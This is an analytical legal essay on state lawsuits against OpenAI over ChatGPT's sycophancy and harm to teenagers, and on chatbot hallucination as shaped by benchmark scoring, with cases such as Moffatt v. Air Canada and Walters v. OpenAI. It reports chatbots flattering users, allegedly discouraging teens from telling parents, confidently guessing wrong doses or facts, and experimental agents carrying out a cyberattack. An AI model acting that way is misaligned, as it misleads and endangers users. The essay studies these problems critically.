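OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is evidence against the claim that it wanted flattery. Florida describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI "rolled out in 2025", but OpenAI began removing that version within days. A company that wanted flattery might still have withdrawn the update out of embarrassment. If the chance of a withdrawal was 50 per cent with that aim and 90 per cent without it, the probability that OpenAI wanted flattery falls to about 15 per cent, below where it started.

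One strong document could reverse this. Suppose discovery produced a test in which a less flattering model shortened conversations, and a message from an executive rejecting the model for that reason. If such evidence would be 30 per cent likely with the alleged aim and 2 per cent likely without it, the probability that OpenAI had that aim rises from 15 to about 73 per cent. Other people will choose a different starting probability, and perhaps they should, but in this example the document raises the estimate by nearly 60 points, compared with a change of a few points from the chat logs.

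"Purposeful" covers several different claims. OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT to be likeable, which the company is unlikely to deny. It may also have wanted people to use ChatGPT more. Florida makes the more serious claim that OpenAI pursued greater use regardless of truth or safety, but ChatGPT's behaviour is poor evidence for that.

### Warnings and statements

Florida has a second set of allegations, which rest on what people at OpenAI said and did. They support knowledge and recklessness better than purpose:

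- In 2023 OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes".
- In 2024 it allegedly brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and replaced months of testing with one week.
- Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. An employee later said that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.
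- Jan Leike, who led a team on controlling advanced AI, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Of these sources, the GPT-4 report best supports the violence allegations, because it names the danger and comes from OpenAI. If witnesses confirm the account of the launch, much of which comes from press reports so far, it would help show that OpenAI took too little care.

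None of this evidence is specifically about flattery, though. The team whose work was "squeezed" before the GPT-4o launch evaluated catastrophic risks, and another month of that work might not have revealed that the model agreed with people too much. Florida also quotes Altman's old remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". This is weak evidence that he foresaw what happened to Brooks, a lonely man with a mathematical theory, because someone can worry about rogue superintelligence without ever thinking about cases like his.

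OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" is the closest thing to an admission. Florida applies it to the model that Adam Raine and several others used. But OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, which Adam never used, so the state would need separate evidence about his version.

Florida cites no internal measurement of sycophancy and no test of whether sycophancy kept people online. The FTC had that sort of evidence against Amazon after a long investigation. Florida may get similar evidence in discovery.

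### Florida can win without purpose

None of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit requires proof that OpenAI intended to get users addicted. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two strict liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

The Florida act's test for deception, much like the FTC's, depends on the likely effect on a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair under the act if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Proof of a bad purpose would help to satisfy the first four adjectives, which resemble a factor the FTC abandoned in 1980, but substantial injury can satisfy that second requirement instead. Florida also pleads the federal substantial injury test.

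In Florida, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation require wilfulness, but not proof of purpose. A company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness can be enough.

Gross negligence and fraud both require more than ordinary negligence. For gross negligence, Florida alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded people's lives and safety. For fraud, the state seems to plead too little. It alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes only negligence.

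In its public summary, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office mainly accuses OpenAI of having "knowingly released" a dangerous product while concealing the risks. That accusation is more promising than the one about purpose.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states coordinated the suits, used the same outside counsel and included long identical passages in their complaints. The complaints therefore should not count as eight independent investigations.

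The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They point to its non-profit origins, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12 and 13 that it gave its app. They cite its products' sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. A second group of claims concerns children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

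Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California's November suit concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents, not how ChatGPT treats its users (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

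Deception about safety is a sensible claim to lead with, for the same reasons as in the New Mexico and Kentucky cases. Section 230 is little obstacle to it, and the states do not have to resolve whether ChatGPT is a product or explain why the model wrote what it did. Meta's loss in New Mexico and its later settlement with nearly every state must have made the approach more attractive.

Most of these states also set a low standard for the defendant's state of mind. The table gives the general rule in each state's main consumer protection statute, though the wording varies and some suits also rely on other laws.

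| State | To prove that a false statement about a product is unlawful | To obtain a civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Arizona, Montana | No state of mind | Knew or should have known |
| West Virginia | No state of mind | Repeated and wilful violations |
| Iowa, Nebraska | No state of mind | Nothing further |
| Idaho, Kansas | Knew or had reason to know | Nothing further |
| Arkansas | Knowledge | Nothing further |

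Arkansas is only a partial exception, because its statute also has a general ban on deceptive practices that does not mention knowledge. In Arizona and Iowa, hiding a material fact is unlawful only if the seller intended others to rely on the concealment. A state that accuses OpenAI of failing to warn about sycophancy may therefore have to prove more than one that accuses it of falsely promising safety.

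The promises are not ideal for the states' case. Florida relies on OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI can say that the first describes an aspiration. The second is more specific, but a safeguard can help without always working. Conversations from early 2025 are also weak evidence of whether a 2026 statement was true, since OpenAI added parental controls and other protections in between. The states need evidence of recent failures and some idea of how common they are.

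### The letter of December 2025

Ten months before the eight suits, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about sycophantic and otherwise harmful chatbot replies. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), the group demanded more quality control and stronger safeguards, and pointed to numerous incidents involving vulnerable people.

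The letter could matter for penalties, because after receiving it OpenAI could not easily claim it had no reason to think regulators objected to such behaviour. The FTC used its March 2021 notice to Amazon in a similar way. The OpenAI letter is less useful as proof that the company knew about sycophancy, because OpenAI had published its own account of the problem seven months earlier. A letter to a whole industry also doesn't identify which of a company's models is at fault.

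The letter is useful for conduct from December 2025 onwards, so it also cannot establish what OpenAI knew when Adam Raine or Brooks was using ChatGPT. If the states can show that a model released in 2026 still endorsed delusions at a rate OpenAI had measured, the letter and the measurement together would make a good case that OpenAI knew.

### OpenAI's answers and the first rulings

OpenAI told Levy that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that its teenage version has safeguards against self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

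These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that ChatGPT has hooked teenagers in general, but weak evidence about the teenagers the states are worried about. If 980 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and another 20 use it for four hours, the average is still below 15 minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it at night, as Adam did. A company that can calculate the average can also find the 20, which makes it harder for the company to say it didn't know about them.

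OpenAI has explained more of its legal position in private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT about his weapon and about when the student union was busiest. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Florida makes allegations about the same shooting, so OpenAI may use these arguments against the state's negligence and strict liability counts, but they do not address the allegation that OpenAI misled parents about safety.

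The early rulings in Florida's own case have been about whether it belongs in state or federal court. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the federal court returned it in September. Florida had cited a federal children's privacy law as part of its state consumer claims, and the court held that this did not give federal courts jurisdiction.

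On 28 September Florida asked for a court order to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* that the attorney general's reason is that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. This is in tension with the claim that the harmful behaviour is purposeful. Florida could reconcile the two by arguing that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to hold people's attention and then could not control how far it went, but it would then be alleging recklessness rather than purpose.

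## Chatbots that guess instead of saying they do not know

Florida's suit also alleges that ChatGPT is unreliable. A wrong answer is even weaker evidence of a bad purpose than flattery, since flattery may bring customers back and a wrong date doesn't benefit OpenAI. But developers choose how to score their models in training and testing, and the usual scoring rewards guessing over answering "I don't know".

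Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so the paper is also evidence of what people at that company understood.

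### Why guessing scores higher

The errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If that birthday appears rarely or never in its training text, the model can still produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts at this stage should be at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

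Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the paper argues that it often fails to because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors.

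Their remedy is to tell the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

Suppose a father has lost the label from his daughter's medicine and asks a chatbot how much to give her. Pharmacies sell the syrup in two strengths, and the weaker one makes up 60 per cent of sales. A dose of 5 ml is right for the weaker syrup but twice the proper dose of the stronger one. The model's confidence in "5 ml" is therefore 0.6. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

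| Scoring | Average score for "5 ml" | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right or wrong | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong answer costs 3 points | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |

The best policy changes from guessing to abstaining, although the model knows exactly as much about the syrup as before. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2. The later version in the journal Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has 3.)

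This argument about incentives proves that guessing earns the highest score, but it does not measure how much of any particular chatbot's guessing comes from the pursuit of scores. The connection is most direct when developers train a model on a test's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the training it describes, a response without the right number earns nothing, so admitting ignorance scores no better than a wrong answer. In other cases, a developer could fairly say that outsiders wrote the tests, but it still chose its training rewards, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's feedback training.

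### What abstaining costs

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for the public, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of this table apply the penalties after the test. Neither model was told about them before answering.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
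|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, although it is wrong three times out of four. The newer model scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, so anyone who thinks errors do even slight harm should prefer it. Both did poorly enough that, with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have outscored them.

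Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Nature version, then added a sentence to the prompt telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit. This change alone cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63 to 1.5 per cent and raised its errors from 21 to 77 per cent, and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy.

Instructions work less well in the cautious direction. When the team told four larger models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four still guessed so often that they scored below zero. A simple check helped more, in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The next table shows results on 4,326 questions for models that had not been told about penalties. The figures for wrong answers follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report.

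| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The check also lowered every model's accuracy, the number developers usually advertise. The questions were obscure (one asked when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president), so the trade-off might be better or worse for questions about medicine.

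### Results in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test designed to favour declining to answer over guessing wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions in fields that include health and law. Scores run from −100 to 100, and models lose points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer.

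Artificial Analysis found in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent. But it gave wrong answers more often than its peers and admitted ignorance less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Later in the year, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra the top overall score of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The Claude model answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Its score implies that it got roughly 24 per cent wrong and declined only about 9 per cent, so it was still guessing at most of what it did not know.

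On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79 per cent, and two Gemini 4 models as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard. But Gemini 4's rate is good evidence that a leading developer can now build a model that seldom guesses.

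The scoring has begun to change too. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining, from its main index and added AA-Omniscience. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The 2025 paper recommended changes like these, but many developers still report accuracy first.

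### Claims and warnings about errors

Two consumer protection cases about hallucination concerned what companies told their customers. Neither turned on why the model made mistakes.

Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals software that summarises patients' records for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. In late August 2024 the parties asked a court to approve a settlement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces paid no civil penalty. For five years the company must avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and tell customers about any known or reasonably discoverable harmful uses of its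 products. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately.

A claim of this kind does not generally require proof that the seller meant to mislead. Counting errors can be enough to disprove the advertised rate. Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 summaries and finds three severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, that would happen in only about one such sample in 6,500. Supporting the rate takes far more checking than refuting it. To be 95 per cent confident in its figure, Pieces would have needed to check around 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The settlement did not determine whether the figure was right, and the answer would have depended heavily on which errors counted as "severe".

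The Italian competition authority's case against DeepSeek concerned a missing warning. DeepSeek's chatbot had told users that its replies were AI-generated and "for reference only", but not in Italian. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, the company argued in its defence that hallucinations are unavoidable for everyone in the industry and that it was already working to reduce them.

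In December 2025 the authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments and closed the case. The company promised a permanent Italian notice below the chat box telling users to verify replies, an extra notice when someone asks about medicine, law or money, and technical work to reduce errors. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) later announced similar outcomes for Mistral and NOVA AI. It closed all three cases without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. As in the UPC case, it did not need evidence that anyone had intended to mislead consumers. The errors mattered only because they created a risk that users needed to know about.

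DeepSeek's defence is partly right, because no model can know everything. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that some invention follows from learning to predict text well. But the proof applies to models that have not yet been trained to decline questions. OpenAI states in its summary that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Developers can therefore reduce how often a model presents a guess as a fact.

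### Moffatt: carelessness inferred from a wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused a refund.

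In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

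The required state of mind was negligence, but the decision mentions no evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested. Air Canada did not explain what kind of system it was. The tribunal seems to have inferred carelessness from the chatbot's wrong answer, the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website, and the airline's failure to explain the difference.

That inference is reasonable when a company's chatbot describes the company's own refund policy, because the company knows the right answer and can check the chatbot against it. It is weaker for a general chatbot that answers questions on every subject. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, and the airline defended itself poorly, presenting no test results for its chatbot.

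### Walters: a known risk is not enough

OpenAI did bring evidence of its precautions when the American radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it said it could not read documents on the internet. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the real lawsuit contained no such accusation.

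Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the three grounds on which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen several warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things. Walters had not proved fault, and he had also admitted suffering no damage.

Walters needed to prove at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher, and the false summary proved only that ChatGPT had made an error. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, since no amount of care could then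 protect a developer.

Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or being aware that it probably is. AEI quotes the judge, who saw no evidence that anyone at the company could have known in advance that Riehl would probably get a false answer. Few plaintiffs could meet that standard, because nobody at a chatbot company normally reads a reply before the user does.

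Parts of the ruling may not last. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court judged OpenAI against an industry standard that OpenAI, because of its size, more or less sets. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will carry the same weight as people come to trust chatbots more. Riehl was also unusually well informed, and a parent asking about a child's medicine is less likely to spot a mistake.

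An outside brief, quoted in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, proposed asking whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false summary. This is a better test than whether OpenAI knew about hallucinations in general. Walters might have met it, because ChatGPT had already correctly told Riehl that it could not open the link, and a safer design would have kept giving that reply however often he asked.

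### A wrong dose under three legal tests

Suppose the chatbot tells the father "Give her 5 ml", without mentioning that the medicine comes in two strengths. His bottle holds the stronger one, and his daughter goes to hospital.

A deception claim would not require proof of the company's state of mind. The reply is false for this bottle, and a dose is obviously material. The company would say that a model's reply is not its own representation, and that it told the father to check in a notice under the chat box. That defence is weak if the same notice appears under every reply, because it doesn't help him tell a guess from a well-known fact. A regulator would have an easier case if the company had advertised its chatbot's medical accuracy, because the company itself would have made the claim, as Pieces did.

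In a negligence case, the father has to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. The obvious one is to have the model ask about the strength or send him to a pharmacist. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot gets 100,000 such questions a year, answers all of them with 60 per cent confidence, and is wrong 40,000 times. If one wrong answer in 2,000 puts a child in hospital at a cost of $20,000, the expected loss is $400,000. Abstaining would cost the company $50,000 and each parent $2 worth of time on the telephone, or $250,000 in all. Because that is less than the expected loss, the company is negligent under Learned Hand's formula if it lets the model guess.

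The abstention threshold, t, comes from much the same calculation, applied to a single reply. A right answer saves the parent a $2 call. A wrong answer also saves the $2 but causes $10 of expected harm, a net loss of $8. The loss from a wrong answer is four times the gain from a right one, so t/(1 − t) should be 4 and t should be 80 per cent. If only one wrong answer in 5,000 put a child in hospital, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent, and a guess made with 60 per cent confidence would be reasonable. A developer cannot do this calculation for every question, but it can set a higher threshold for questions about doses than for film trivia.

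In a design-defect claim, the father would not have to prove carelessness, but the court would have to decide whether the chatbot is a product. This is a bigger problem here than with sycophancy, because a single wrong dose closely resembles the error in the Austrian newspaper column that printed hours instead of minutes, which the Court of Justice treated as bad information in a sound product. The father would have a stronger claim if he argued that the model states guesses and facts in the same confident tone, and supported this with tests on many questions. Under California's consumer-expectations test, he could add that ordinary parents expect a source that gives an exact dose to have some basis for it.

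### Whether publication makes the harm foreseeable

Kalai and Vempala warned in 2023 that hallucinations in healthcare "could be life threatening". By September 2025 OpenAI had explained why models guess, and had written that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers "to build models that guess rather than hold back". Negligence law requires a company to foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular patient or medicine. A developer that released a medical chatbot in 2026 could therefore hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that the chatbot would confidently give a wrong dose.

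Walters lost even though the judge accepted that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes, so foreseeability alone was not enough. The later research helps plaintiffs more by describing precautions, such as penalising errors or comparing two answers, and measuring how well they work, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked. Plaintiffs could use it against other developers as well as OpenAI, because anyone in the industry could have read the papers, but it is much weaker evidence against a model released in 2023.

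The papers do not establish that OpenAI trained any particular model to guess, and the company can point out that its newer model abstained far more than its older one. A court should also be wary of treating a published account of an industry-wide problem as a confession, because that would discourage companies from publishing. Punitive damages would require something closer to Amazon's reversal of its clearer pages. For example, a jury could find conscious disregard if a developer tested a version that declined to answer questions about doses when it was uncertain, saw fewer dangerous answers, and went back to the guessing version because it ranked higher on a leaderboard.

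### A model that abstains more as the safer design

A chatbot that declines more questions is still a chatbot, so a court that faulted one for guessing would not be condemning a whole category of product. The check that compares two answers shows that the change is feasible, though the check requires more computing. It is harder to judge how much usefulness the safer version may lose. Someone who gets "I don't know" may call a pharmacist, but may also guess or ask a worse chatbot.

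The loss of useful answers varies a good deal between models. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36 per cent of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94 per cent of the questions it should have, and under 4 per cent of those it should have answered. A plaintiff who offered Qwen as the alternative design would probably lose, because it declines too many answerable questions. Mistral is a more convincing example, although it answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly.

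A plaintiff can also propose a chatbot that is cautious only about certain subjects. DeepSeek agreed to show Italian users an extra notice when they ask about medicine, so it must have some way of recognising such questions. A developer that can recognise them could also apply a stricter threshold to them, while still letting the model guess about other subjects.

The father would still have to prove that the safer version would have helped his daughter. His experts could ask each version his question 100 times. If the original answers "5 ml" 95 times and the alternative asks about the strength 90 times, causation is fairly clear. If the alternative also answers "5 ml" most of the time, its better average on other questions will not help him.
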